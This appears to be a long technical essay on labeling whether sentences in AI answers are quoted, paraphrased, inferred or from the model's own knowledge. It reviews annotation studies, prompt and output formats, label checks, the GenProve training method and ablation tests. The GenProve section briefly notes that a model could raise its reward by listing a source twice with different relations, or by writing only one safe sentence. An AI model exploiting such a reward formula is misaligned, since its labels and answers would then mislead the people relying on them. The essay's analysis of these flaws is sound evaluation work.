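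Splitting "inferred" into deduction, induction and support that depends on assumptions would also help readers know what to do, because they check the premises of a deduction but have to judge whether an assumption is plausible. The difficulty is telling the categories apart. TROVE's annotators, who had only four types to choose from, agreed less about the type of a link than about which sentences to link. Categories based on assumptions also multiply quickly, as Sarkar and colleagues warn. Their examples involve a background fact (a cat is an animal), a reading of a word ("revenue" means total revenue) and a standard (what counts as doing well), and the sentence about Dr. Okafor's risks adds a rule about how people behave. If each kind had its own label, annotators would apply the labels inconsistently and readers would have to learn them all.

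A simpler solution is to keep one label for inferences and have the model state the main assumption in words beside it. Readers don't have to learn new labels, and they can judge the assumption directly. But a program can't score free text as easily as a fixed category, and the model may state a harmless assumption and leave out the doubtful one.

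## Where paraphrase ends and inference begins

A paraphrase adds no claim to its source. Deciding what counts as an added claim is difficult, because small changes of wording can add one. Here are six changes that a model might make while rewording a source.

| Change | Source | Model's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped hedge | "Dr. Okafor probably approved the March trial." | Dr. Okafor approved the March trial. |
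| Widened scope | "Dr. Okafor approved every trial at the Harwick site." | Dr. Okafor approved every trial the company ran. |
| Resolved pronoun | "She approved the March trial." (The sentence before it is about Dr. Okafor.) | Dr. Okafor approved the March trial. |
| Cat called an animal | "The cat sat on the mat." | An animal sat on the mat. |
| Correlation restated as a cause | "Sites with weekly inspections had fewer injuries." | Weekly inspections reduced injuries. |
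| Implicature | "Some of the Harwick trials passed inspection." | Not all of the Harwick trials passed inspection. |

The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *implicature* for something a speaker or writer implies without stating it. Someone who writes "some" usually means "not all", since "all" would have been just as easy to write.

### Four tests

The strictest test for a paraphrase is whether the source and the sentence entail each other, which is how Worledge and colleagues define the term. A looser test requires only that the source entail the sentence.

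The "According to the source" test comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who told annotators to apply it strictly and assume nothing beyond the text. Annotators also had to reject a sentence that was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details.

The last test comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which Sarkar and colleagues suggest as a starting point for a set of labels. The test is to identify the warrant, or premise, needed to get from the source to the sentence. In its simplest form, any step that needs a premise counts as an inference.

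The table applies the tests to the six changes and to three of the earlier sentences about Dr. Okafor.

| Sentence | Entailment both ways | Entailment one way | "According to the source" | Premise the step needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial at the Harwick site had Dr. Okafor's approval. | Pass | Pass | Pass | To approve a trial is to give it approval |
| Dr. Okafor approved the March trial (from Sources A and B). | Fail | Pass | Pass | "Harwick" means the Harwick site |
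| Dr. Okafor knew the risks of the March trial. | Fail | Fail | Fail | Whoever approves a trial knows its risks |
| Dropped hedge | Fail | Fail | Fail | What is probable here is true |
| Widened scope | Fail | Fail | Fail | The same person approves trials at every site |
| Resolved pronoun | Pass | Pass | Pass | "She" refers to Dr. Okafor |
| Cat called an animal | Fail | Pass | Pass | Cats are animals |
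| Correlation restated as a cause | Fail | Fail | Fail | Nothing else explains the difference |
| Implicature | Fail | Fail | Disputed | The writer would have written "all" if all had passed |

Requiring the source and the claim to entail each other is too strict a test for paraphrase. It rejects "An animal sat on the mat" because the sentence drops a detail, even though it adds nothing and the reader only has to check one passage. Requiring only that the source entail the claim is too loose, because it accepts the deduction about the March trial, which no passage states.

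The "According to the source" test has a similar weakness. Rashkin and colleagues describe a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*. They accept the sentence that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to calculate his age. The test therefore works well for rejecting unsupported sentences but doesn't separate paraphrases from valid deductions.

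The strict instructions catch some faults that entailment misses. Suppose a source states that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial and withdrew the approval a week later. The source entails "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial," but an annotator following the strict instructions would reject that sentence for leaving out the withdrawal.

Every row has a premise in the last column, so if needing a premise made a statement an inference, nothing would count as a paraphrase. But the premises differ greatly. "Cats are animals" is part of knowing English, whereas "nothing else explains the difference" could easily be false, because the sites with weekly inspections might also be newer or have fewer workers. Readers can see what to doubt if the premise is written down.

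### Comparing the claims one by one

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, offer a test that comes closer to separating paraphrase from inference. They built VeriGray, a dataset of 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries, and had two annotators check each sentence. A sentence that the document entails is *explicitly supported* if every event, relation or state in it has an equivalent in the document, and *implicitly supported* if at least one does not.

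One document in the dataset reports that Eugene received the 2021 world athletics championships, and that the 2007 event "was also awarded without a bidding process". A summary adds that this was not the first time the championships had been awarded without bidding. The document entails this without stating it, so the sentence is implicitly supported. The deduction that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial is also implicitly supported, because it follows from the two sources but neither states it.

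Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Entailed Between the Lines*. An explicit entailment follows from the meanings of the words and the grammar, including synonyms and pronouns. An implied one takes a further step, such as reasoning logically, using knowledge of the world or working out what a speaker meant. In one of their examples, a shopper who has forgotten his bag tells the clerk that he needs to buy one. The explicit entailment is that he needs a bag, and the implied one is that the store doesn't give out free bags.

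The two definitions appear to conflict on the cat example. Ding and colleagues would call the sentence implicitly supported, because "an animal" is less specific than "the cat" and so isn't equivalent to it. Havaldar and colleagues would probably call it explicit, because it follows from the meaning of "cat". The second answer is more useful for provenance labels, because a reader who checks the sentence has no reasoning to examine.

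A small change to the rule of Ding and colleagues separates paraphrase from inference. Each claim in a paraphrase should match a claim in the source that is about the same people, things and times, and is at least as certain and detailed. Calling a cat an animal or leaving out a detail then counts as paraphrase, but dropping "probably" or changing the scope does not. Ding and colleagues apply a similar rule for certainty when they instruct models to check summaries. A sentence may be weaker or less certain than the document, but a stronger or more certain one should count as fabricated.

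Connecting words can also introduce inferences. If a source reports that Dr. Okafor approved a trial and that the trial began in March, "the trial began because Dr. Okafor approved it" adds a causal claim.

### Why the line moves with background knowledge

Even ordinary reading depends on unstated premises, which readers don't notice when they all share them. The passage about George Harrison calls *Wonderwall Music* "his debut solo album". Rashkin and colleagues point out that a reader who takes "his" to mean Harrison's relies on knowing that George is usually a man's name and that musicians release albums.

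Readers don't all share the same background knowledge. In VeriGray, a document reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans will read this as the same fact in other words, since the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Someone who has never watched golf can't verify it from the document. Rashkin and colleagues define their test by the judgment of a "generic hearer", an imagined typical reader, but Ding and colleagues object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge these differences and ask five annotators to judge each example.

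Ding and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of the document and everything else as outside knowledge. They use a separate class, *out-dependent*, for sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge, and the annotator has to cite a web page for the missing fact. In VeriGray, about 61% of the sentences were explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported and 9% out-dependent, while roughly 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document.

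A provenance label would mark an out-dependent sentence as an inference from the source and the model's own knowledge. When Ding and colleagues asked GPT-5 and several other models to classify sentences, the models mostly mistook out-dependent ones for supported ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have filled in the missing fact from memory without recognizing that they had.

The line between knowledge of the language and outside knowledge isn't always clear. To a sports reporter, "won a green jacket" is nearly a synonym for "won the Masters". A practical rule is to count a substitution as paraphrase if a general dictionary supports it, and as inference if the reader would need an encyclopedia. Under this rule, replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" is paraphrase, but replacing "won a green jacket" with "won the Masters" is inference. An answer written only for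 specialists could use the field's glossary in place of the general dictionary.

### How well annotators agree: TROVE

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people can apply such labels consistently. For their TROVE dataset, annotators found the source sentences behind each sentence of a target text and labeled each link as quotation, compression, inference or others.

The texts come from three public datasets in English and Chinese and cover news, government reports, meetings, dialogues and scientific papers. The annotation had three stages:

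1. Three search programs each picked the ten source sentences most relevant to a target sentence, and the researchers kept those that at least two programs had found.
2. GPT-4o chose the likely sources among these candidates and described each link with one of ten detailed types, such as paraphrase, fusion or generalization. The researchers then merged these into the four labels.
3. Eight graduate students checked GPT-4o's work against the documents and added source sentences it had missed. They spent about 510 hours on 4,388 English and 811 Chinese sentences.

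Different annotators worked independently on the same tenth of the examples, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Documents | Agreement on source sentences | Agreement on relation type |
|---|---|---|
| Single, Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Single, English | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Multiple, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.62 |
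| Multiple, English | 0.60 | 0.49 |

In every group, the annotators agreed less about the relation than about the sources, with kappa 0.09 to 0.12 lower. The true gap could be larger or smaller, since kappa depends on how often each label occurs and the two tasks have different labels. All the scores may also be too high, because the annotators started from the same GPT-4o suggestions. Zhu and colleagues don't report agreement for each label, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was about compression and inference. The TROVE materials also define paraphrase inconsistently, which probably added to the disagreement.

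Havaldar and colleagues got a higher kappa, 0.71, when annotators sorted 200 sentences as explicit, implied, neutral or contradictory, but their conditions were much easier. The annotators were the paper's own authors, who had practiced together, and a model had written most of the sentences to fit one of the categories, so fewer were borderline than in real summaries.

Zhu and colleagues also tested eleven models on TROVE. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best overall when given the candidate sentences from the search programs. Its average F1 score was 65 out of 100 for finding the sources and 39 for identifying the relations. F1 combines how many of the correct links a model found with how many of its links were correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

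The kinds of errors GPT-4o made are more informative than its scores. Of the 672 links that annotators marked as inference, GPT-4o classified 299 correctly and called 311 compression, the label that covers summaries and, in one of TROVE's definitions, paraphrases. A reader who relied on those labels would have taken almost half of the inferences for condensed versions of the source. GPT-4o also called 533 quotations compression, but that error only makes a reader check the wording of a copied sentence.

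### People disagree about entailment itself

Some of the disagreement would remain even under the clearest instructions, because people differ about what a text entails. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) in which 50 people rated each pair of texts on a graded scale, and their disagreements were reproducible. The pairs came from five widely used datasets. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) notes that those datasets had reported high overall agreement, even though people disagreed about particular examples.

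Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, add that the ratings fit a model with several clusters better than one with a single center. People often split into groups, and averaging their ratings would hide the two readings.

Jiang and de Marneffe then looked for the causes in 450 pairs with about 100 votes each. For each of these pairs, only three of the five original annotators had agreed on a label, so the votes exaggerate how often people disagree about ordinary sentences. Several of the pairs resemble the hard cases:

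| Text | Statement | Votes that the text entails it |
|---|---|---|
| Technological advances "generally come in waves". | Advances in electronics come in waves. | 82 |
| One character calls something absurd, and Sir James nods. | Sir James thinks it's absurd. | 63 |
| 58 percent of a hospital company's beds "lie empty". | 58 percent of the beds are empty, said the report. | 97 |

Most people accepted the statement about electronics, even though it drops "generally" and narrows the scope. The one about Sir James depends on what a nod means. The hospital example matters most for provenance labels. It adds a report that the text never mentions, and nearly everybody accepted the addition, probably because it seemed too minor to affect the answer. But in an answer with citations, it usually matters who said something.

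Jiang and de Marneffe found other disagreements that came from vague words. In one text, someone complains that a place, perhaps a stadium, isn't large enough and that about 40,000 people squeezed into it. Three of the five annotators thought this entailed that the place "doesn't hold many people", and two thought it contradicted that. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats such disagreement as a normal part of understanding language rather than an error to remove, and identifies ambiguity in the texts as a central cause.

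Expertise also affects these judgments. Rashkin and colleagues compared the regular annotators' judgments with those of two of the paper's authors on 50 examples from each of two tasks. Most disagreements involved vague wording, and the authors were usually stricter. In one document, for example, the sentence about a charity's founding gives only the surname "mayer", while the answer names John Mayer as the founder. The regular annotators accepted the answer, but the authors thought it was unclear whether the document was about the same person.

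### Additions that readers welcome

Some additions are unsupported but harmless or even useful, like the sentence about Antarctica in the simplified penguin passage. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, created labels for them. Their annotators checked 660 summaries by ten models and marked any suspicious wording as one of the following:

- *Unwanted*, if the passage contradicted it (*intrinsic*), or if it was neither supported, inferable nor factual (*extrinsic*).
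- *Benign*, if the passage didn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning did, so that a reader would find it acceptable or welcome.
- *Questionable*, if different people might disagree about whether it was unsupported at all.

Agreement between annotators, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.75 when the researchers counted only the consistent and unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.68 when they grouped benign with consistent, and to 0.58 when they also counted questionable as a third category. Before the annotators discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. The summaries were harder than usual because the researchers had picked ones on which automatic detectors disagreed.

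Ding and colleagues reused some of FaithBench's documents and argue that its labels "benign" and "questionable" are too subjective to apply consistently. One summary described the 46th year of the Booker Prize as the 2014 prize. All of the FaithBench annotators marked the summary as consistent, although working out the year requires outside knowledge.

"Benign" is also a poor substitute for a provenance label. It indicates whether a reader would mind the addition, and it covers both logical conclusions and facts from the model's memory, which need different checks. A developer who wants to keep benign additions still has to label the conclusions "inferred" and the remembered facts "own knowledge".

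Programs have become better at the simpler task of separating unacceptable additions from the rest. The best detector in the original FaithBench test reached a balanced accuracy of 58%; guessing would give 50%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% on the same data for a newer method that uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge.

### A decision procedure

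An annotator could combine the useful parts of these tests as follows.

1. Rewrite the sentence so that it makes sense on its own, with names instead of pronouns. Skip it if it makes no claim, as in "Would you like to know more?"
2. Search the sources for the exact words of the original sentence. If a source contains them and the context doesn't change their meaning, label the sentence "quoted".
3. Otherwise, list every event, relation and state in the sentence. Include hedges, limits of scope and the names of people or documents to which it attributes a statement. Count words such as "because" and "so" as claims.
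4. Look for each claim in the sources. A match has to concern the same people, things and times, and be at least as certain and as detailed. If every claim has a match and the sentence leaves out nothing that would change a reader's conclusion, label it "paraphrased".
5. If a claim has no match, write down the premise that would connect it to the sources. If the premise is plausible, label the sentence "inferred" and list the passages it depends on. Add "own knowledge" if the premise is an outside fact, and state the premise if a reader might doubt it.
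6. If the sources play no part in the claim, label it "own knowledge".
7. If the sources contradict the claim, or the only available premise is one that a careful reader would reject, send the sentence back for correction. A label can't repair it.

Under this procedure, the resolved pronoun and the cat example are paraphrases. The implicature and the causal claim are inferences, and the causal claim's premise is stated beside it. The dropped hedge is sent back for correction unless another source removes the doubt, because no one should accept the premise that what is probable is true. The widened scope could be an inference or an error. It is a reasonable inference if the company has a single ethics officer for all its sites.

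Some cases remain ambiguous. A vague word such as "many" may match the source for one annotator and not for another. Grammar can also be ambiguous. In one VeriGray summary, a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but not the move, so the sentence is supported if "in 2007" refers to the protests and fabricated if it refers to the move. Summaries of many passages are also hard to classify. If twelve reviews are mostly favorable, "reviewers liked the film" condenses them, but it also generalizes, and the generalization depends on how many favorable reviews are enough. I would label it "inferred" if no source makes the generalization.

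### When in doubt, "inferred"

When it is unclear whether to label a statement "paraphrased" or "inferred", the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a paraphrase is labeled "inferred", the reader loses a little time checking the passage and finding the statement there. If an inference is labeled "paraphrased", the reader may believe the source made the statement and repeat it as the source's own. The hospital example suggests that readers wouldn't notice a small addition even with both texts in front of them. American lawyers mark a similar distinction by writing "see" before a citation when the reader has to take a step to get from the authority to the claim.

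The argument against this rule is that a label on too many sentences loses its meaning. If every implicitly supported or out-dependent sentence in VeriGray had been labeled "inferred", about 22% of all its sentences would carry the label, and the share would be higher in answers to analytical questions. The rule should therefore apply only to sentences still in doubt after the annotator has compared the claims.

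Labeling a paraphrase "inferred" can also mislead. Suppose a hospital's report admits a mistake in technical language, and a model restates the admission in plain words. If the model labels its sentence "inferred", a reader may think the hospital never admitted the mistake. When it matters who said something, the model should quote the passage beside its own sentence.

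## How a system attaches labels to its sentences

An annotator can apply the decision procedure in the previous section sentence by sentence, but a product that answers thousands of questions a day needs the model, or a program around it, to produce the labels. The simplest way is to ask for them in the prompt. Developers can also make the label a required field of the output, have the model choose its evidence before writing, check the labels with a program, or train a model to write them.

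### Instructions in the prompt

OpenAI's grounding rules for GPT-5.4 instruct it to label any statement that is "an inference rather than a directly supported fact". They also instruct it to attribute each side when sources conflict and to narrow its answer when the sources are insufficient.

The block doesn't define "directly supported" or specify what the label looks like. A model could comply by starting a sentence with "This suggests", adding a tag, or putting a caveat at the end of the answer. People can understand any of these, but a program that displays or counts labels needs one format. A developer who wants provenance labels therefore has to define each one in the prompt, give an example, and state where it goes.

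OpenAI's guides for later models, *Using GPT-5.5*, *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*, omit the rule. The GPT-5.5 guide recommends starting with a fresh prompt instead of carrying over old instructions. Its advice on grounded answers covers which claims need support, how much evidence is enough and when to search again, but not inferences. The closest instruction in the GPT-6 guide is that when an instruction file makes the model stop work, the model should distinguish what the file requires from its own interpretation.

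OpenAI may have dropped the rule because it now favors shorter prompts. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, OpenAI found that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 41–66%. Those tests provide little evidence about whether a model will label its inferences without being told to, so a developer who needs labels should keep the rule and measure its effect.

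Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* shows how an instruction to suppress inferences can go too far, though it doesn't use labels. It gives "What was the profit? Do not infer." as an example of a bad prompt, and warns that such a broad ban can make the model fail at basic arithmetic or at combining information from different parts of a document. The guide recommends a milder restriction, which tells the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the text.

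The same guide has a sample prompt for a "strictly grounded" assistant. This prompt forbids inference and treats anything the text doesn't mention directly as unsupported. If a report gives revenue and costs but no profit, an assistant with the recommended prompt should subtract to find the profit, while one with the strict prompt should reply that the information is not available. A developer who copies either prompt is choosing whether the assistant may make inferences, perhaps without noticing.

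Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature for citing documents, which returns an answer as a series of text blocks, some with citations attached. In one example, the block "the grass is green" has a citation and the block "According to the document," has none. The format doesn't show whether an uncited block is an inference, a statement from the model's own knowledge, or a few linking words.

### A label field in the output

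Instead of asking for labels in prose, a developer can have the model return each sentence as a record with named fields. The usual format for such records is JSON. Here is one for the deduction about Dr. Okafor:

```
{
  "sources": ["A", "B"],
  "premise": "Harwick is the Harwick site",
  "sentence": "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial.",
  "label": "inferred"
}
```

A *schema* lists the fields a record must have and the values each field may take. It can limit "label" to the four provenance labels and "sources" to the identifiers in the prompt, which rules out missing labels and invented sources. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes a feature that makes every response match the developer's schema. This guarantees only the record's form. If the model writes "Dr. Okafor ran the March trial" and labels it "quoted" from Source A, the record matches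 the schema even if Source A doesn't contain that sentence.

Record formats can also interfere with built-in citations. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for JSON alone may produce few or no citations. citeformer's *ADR-013*, a design note for a software library that handles citations, reports that combining Anthropic's citations with its structured outputs returns an error. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field, letting the citation feature attach sources to each line, and turning the lines into records afterward. A developer could also have the model start each line with a label, as in "inferred: Dr. Okafor approved the March trial." The program then has to check that every line has a citation, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee one.

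OpenAI's recommended citation marker has a place for the source identifier and one for the line range, but none for the kind of support. If a developer adds "inferred" as another field, the sample program in OpenAI's guide will read it as a second source identifier. If the added field is "own knowledge", the program will discard the whole citation, because identifiers can't contain spaces. OpenAI also warns that unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, particularly when the model is set to reason briefly or has a hard task. It is safer to leave the marker unchanged and write the label outside it.

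### Choosing the evidence before writing the sentence

The order of the fields matters because a model writes its output from start to finish. If "sentence" comes first, the model has already written the sentence when it gets to "sources", and may cite whichever passage is closest to it. In the record above, the model has to name its sources before it writes the sentence.

The title of a 2024 paper by Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, *Attribute First, Then Generate*, sums up the approach. Wei and colleagues class the paper among methods that link sentences to sources without stating the type of relation. A system that added labels could work like this:

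1. The model selects the passages that bear on the question.
2. It groups them, with one group for each sentence it plans to write, and notes what each sentence should establish.
3. It writes each sentence from its group alone, in a separate request that leaves out the other documents.
4. It, or another model, labels the sentence by comparing it with the group.

For the question about the March trial, the system would pair Source A with Source B in the second step and note "who approved the March trial". The model that writes the sentence then receives two lines of text, and whoever checks the label compares the sentence with those two lines instead of with forty documents. In the 2024 study by Worledge and colleagues, adding citations after the answer was written caused most of the drop in coverage.

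One weakness of this approach is that a passage the model overlooks in the first step can't influence the answer. The guideline system in *SafeLLM* left things out when the model tried to select the smallest safe set of sentences. The model also has to anticipate the conclusion in the second step. If its plan for the question about the two films lists only the directors' nationalities, the answer will include both but not the fact that they differ.

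Hiding the other documents does not remove what the model learned in training, which is where GPT-4 got Elaine Stritch's name. A sentence the model writes from Source A alone may still contain that knowledge, so its label needs checking.

### Checking labels against the text

Each label calls for a different check.

| Label | Check | If the sentence fails | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
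| Quoted | Search the named source for the exact words | Print the source's wording, or remove the quotation marks and test the sentence as a paraphrase | A quotation out of context |
| Paraphrased | Test whether a cited passage entails each claim, and whether the claims match | Test it as an inference | Small additions that seem obvious |
| Inferred | Test whether the passages and the stated premise together entail the sentence | Send it back for correction | A false premise |
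| Own knowledge | Look for evidence outside the sources | Correct or remove it | Whether the model really relied on memory |

The quotation check needs little more than a text search, and Anthropic's *Minimizing hallucinations*, an older guide, suggested string matching for this. The program should ignore trivial differences such as extra spaces or curly quotation marks. It should search only the source given in the label, since the same words may appear elsewhere. It should also reject quotations too short to identify a passage, such as the single word "approved", which would match almost any document about trials.

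A system can also avoid the check by having a program copy quotations straight from the source, so the model never retypes them. The software developer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with naming this design "deterministic quoting." Anthropic's *Citations* works this way. The model outputs pointers to passages and the system extracts the text, so the system can guarantee that each pointer leads to a real place in a document, though the passage there may not support the claim.

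Paraphrases are harder to check. If the model labeled its deduction about the March trial "paraphrased from A and B", a one-way entailment test would still pass it. A program can catch this mislabeling by splitting the sentence into claims and testing each claim against one passage at a time. The sentence about *Bunk'd* makes two claims, a renewal date and a premiere date, and a different passage states each, so "paraphrased" is right. The sentence about the March trial makes one claim that follows only from the two passages together, so the program should relabel it "inferred".

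This test misses inferences from a single passage. For example, the document about the athletics championships entails by itself that 2021 was not the first time without bidding. Catching that label error requires a model judge that compares each claim with the wording of the source. Judges tend to make the more harmful mistake, as GPT-4o did with inferences in TROVE and GPT-5 did with VeriGray sentences that needed outside facts. A judge that shares the writer's training may fill in the same missing facts from memory, so it is sensible to use a different model for the check.

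When a sentence fails its check, the system can *demote* it by giving it a label that leaves more for the reader to check. Suppose the model puts quotation marks around "Dr. Okafor approved all trials at the Harwick site." The source has "every trial" instead of "all trials", so the search fails. The program can then remove the quotation marks and run the paraphrase check, which the sentence should pass.

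Demotion helps less when the judge is weak. Suppose a model labels 100 sentences "paraphrased", of which 20 are really inferences. A judge that catches 45% of the inferences, about GPT-4o's rate on TROVE, and wrongly fails 10% of the true paraphrases will demote 9 inferences and 8 paraphrases, so almost half of the demotions are unnecessary. Of the 83 sentences still labeled "paraphrased", 11 are inferences, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 13%.

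A program should demote a sentence's label no further than "inferred". If it relabeled every unsupported sentence "own knowledge", it would present a misreading of Source A as something the model learned in training. Such a sentence has to go back for correction. Even when a sentence labeled "own knowledge" is correct, comparing texts can't show whether the model would have written it without the sources.

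### GenProve: training a model to write labels

Wei and colleagues (January 2026) trained a model, GenProve, to write the labels itself. GenProve writes a sentence before choosing its evidence, then immediately adds a tag listing the supporting source sentences. Each entry in the tag is a *triple* of document number, sentence number and relation (quotation, compression or inference).

The training data, a dataset called ReFInE, came from a public collection of questions with long answers and several source documents each. The researchers built it in three stages:

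1. They split the answers and the documents into sentences and numbered them.
2. GPT-4o proposed triples for each answer sentence, and three annotators removed or corrected badly formed examples.
3. Three experts checked that the cited sentences supported each answer sentence and that the relation was right. They revised or discarded examples that failed.

The paper reports 12,540 instances for supervised training, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. These figures probably count triples rather than answers, because the dataset has only about 2,900 answers (22,138 triples at 7.64 per answer), and the reported percentages of correctly formatted outputs fit a test set of 658 questions.

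The researchers started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They first used supervised training to teach it to reproduce the reference answers and their tags. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### How GenProve scores an answer

The score, or *reward*, combines two parts:

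> *R* = α × *R*(similarity) + β × *R*(provenance)

The weights α and β set the balance. For the similarity part, a program matches each sentence the model wrote to the reference sentence closest in meaning and measures how much wording the two share. A sentence with no close match scores zero, and the program averages the scores over the model's sentences.

The provenance part works in the other direction. The program takes each reference sentence, finds the closest sentence the model wrote, and compares their triples. Precision is the share of the model's triples that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference triples that the model reproduced. The program combines them as

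> *F1* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and averages the result over the reference sentences, counting zero where no sentence matches closely enough.

A triple counts as correct only if the document, sentence and relation all match. Suppose the reference for "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" lists Source A and Source B, both as inference. Here is how the formula scores some possible tags:

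| The model's triples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A inference, B inference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A inference, B compression | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A inference, C inference | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A inference | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| A inference, B inference, B compression | 2/3 | 1 | 0.8 |

Citing the right sentence with the wrong relation scores 0.5, the same as citing the wrong sentence. The first mistake is much smaller for a reader, who can still check Source B. Leaving out Source B scores higher than either mistake, even though the conclusion depends on it. The formula also treats all wrong relations alike, so calling an inference a quotation scores the same as calling a quotation an inference. A model unsure of the relation can also raise its score by listing Source B twice with different relations.

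Wei and colleagues describe the reward as penalizing sentences whose cited evidence doesn't support them. Neither part of the reward tests this directly, because both compare the model's answer with the reference answer, not with the passages it cites. A well-supported sentence with correct labels earns nothing if the reference answer has no similar sentence.

### What the training achieved

The test compared GenProve with 14 other models, which received the same questions and documents, along with instructions for the tags and one worked example. Wei and colleagues also had a language model score the answers from 0 to 5 on text quality and on each relation.

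| Model | Exact-match F1 (out of 100) | Text quality | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.98 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 4.29 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 4.24 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 4.02 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 4.14 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

GenProve had the best F1 score, but its inference labels were poor, and those of the other models were worse. Since quotation is the most common relation in the dataset, F1 mostly reflects how well a model labels the easiest cases. When Wei and colleagues scored only which documents the model cited, GenProve's F1 rose to 92.4, so it usually found the right document and lost most of its points for citing the wrong sentence or mislabeling the relation.

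GPT-5's low score probably doesn't mean most of its labels were wrong. Nearly all its tags had the right format, but its wording overlapped less with the reference answers than that of the other commercial models, and it did better on compression than any model except GenProve. If GPT-5 reworded passages that the reference answers copied, "compression" would be the right label for its sentences but would still count as an error. GenProve also had an advantage, because it had learned the dataset's patterns from thousands of labels, while the others had seen one example.

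Most of GenProve's improvement came from supervised training, which raised F1 from 32.5 to 50.5. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with about 650 test questions. It raised the judge's overall score more, from 2.62 to 3.14. The judge gave low marks to answers that lacked a relation found in the reference, so reinforcement learning may have taught the model to use the rarer labels more often. The data for that stage also had a larger share of compression and inference than the test set.

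The researchers also removed each part of the reward in turn:

| Version | F1 | BLEU (word overlap with the reference answer) | Judge's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Supervised training only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Provenance reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Similarity reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

With only the provenance reward, the labels matched the references better than in any other version, but the answers got worse. With only the similarity reward, word overlap dropped, which is surprising because that reward is based on shared wording. This may be because it averages over the sentences the model writes, so a model can score well by writing only one safe sentence. The provenance reward averages over the reference sentences, so it penalizes omissions.

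### Limits of GenProve's references

All of these scores depend on references that GPT-4o drafted and experts corrected. Reviewers tend to accept borderline suggestions, so some of GPT-4o's errors probably remain. The experts were also asked to check whether the cited sentences were sufficient, but they weren't asked to find others that would serve as well. A model therefore loses points for citing a different sentence that contains the same fact.

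Human raters who scored 200 test questions ranked the models much as the judge did, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of average scores. This supports the ranking, but the judge could still be wrong about many individual labels. The compared models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the low inference scores may not apply to current models.

A developer who used GenProve's labels in a product would still need the text checks. Some sentences that GenProve labels as quotations are reworded and would fail an exact search, and the program should relabel them "paraphrased".

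## Testing a label by removing the source

The labels "inferred from A and B" and "own knowledge" partly describe what caused the model to write a sentence. Comparing the sentence with its sources can't show that cause, so testing the label also requires examining the model. Most tests do this by changing the input and running the model again.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The simplest test is *leave-one-out* ablation. A program keeps the finished answer, deletes one passage from the prompt, and recalculates the probability of each sentence in the answer. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model scores the existing answer without writing a new one, and a single run scores every sentence.

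Suppose an answer about Dr. Okafor's trials includes "The March trial took place at Harwick", labeled "paraphrased from B". Here are some invented results:

| Sources in the prompt | Probability of the sentence | Log-odds | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 1.39 | |
| All except A | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| All except B | 0.05 | −2.94 | 4.33 |

The *log-odds* of a probability *p* are

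> logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Log-odds suit this comparison better than plain probabilities, because the same change in probability can be trivial or large. A fall from 0.80 to 0.78 is slight, whereas a fall from 0.021 to 0.001 makes the sentence 21 times less likely. In the table, deleting Source B makes the sentence very unlikely, so B contributed to it. Source A also mentions Harwick but hardly affects the result. (Most real sentences have much lower probabilities than these. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each make a sentence with a probability of about 0.01.)

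The sentence about ethics committees, labeled "paraphrased from C", gives a different result. Suppose its probability is 0.80 with all the sources and 0.75 with none of them. Its log-odds fall by only 0.29, so Source C was not needed to produce the sentence, even though the label is true of the text.

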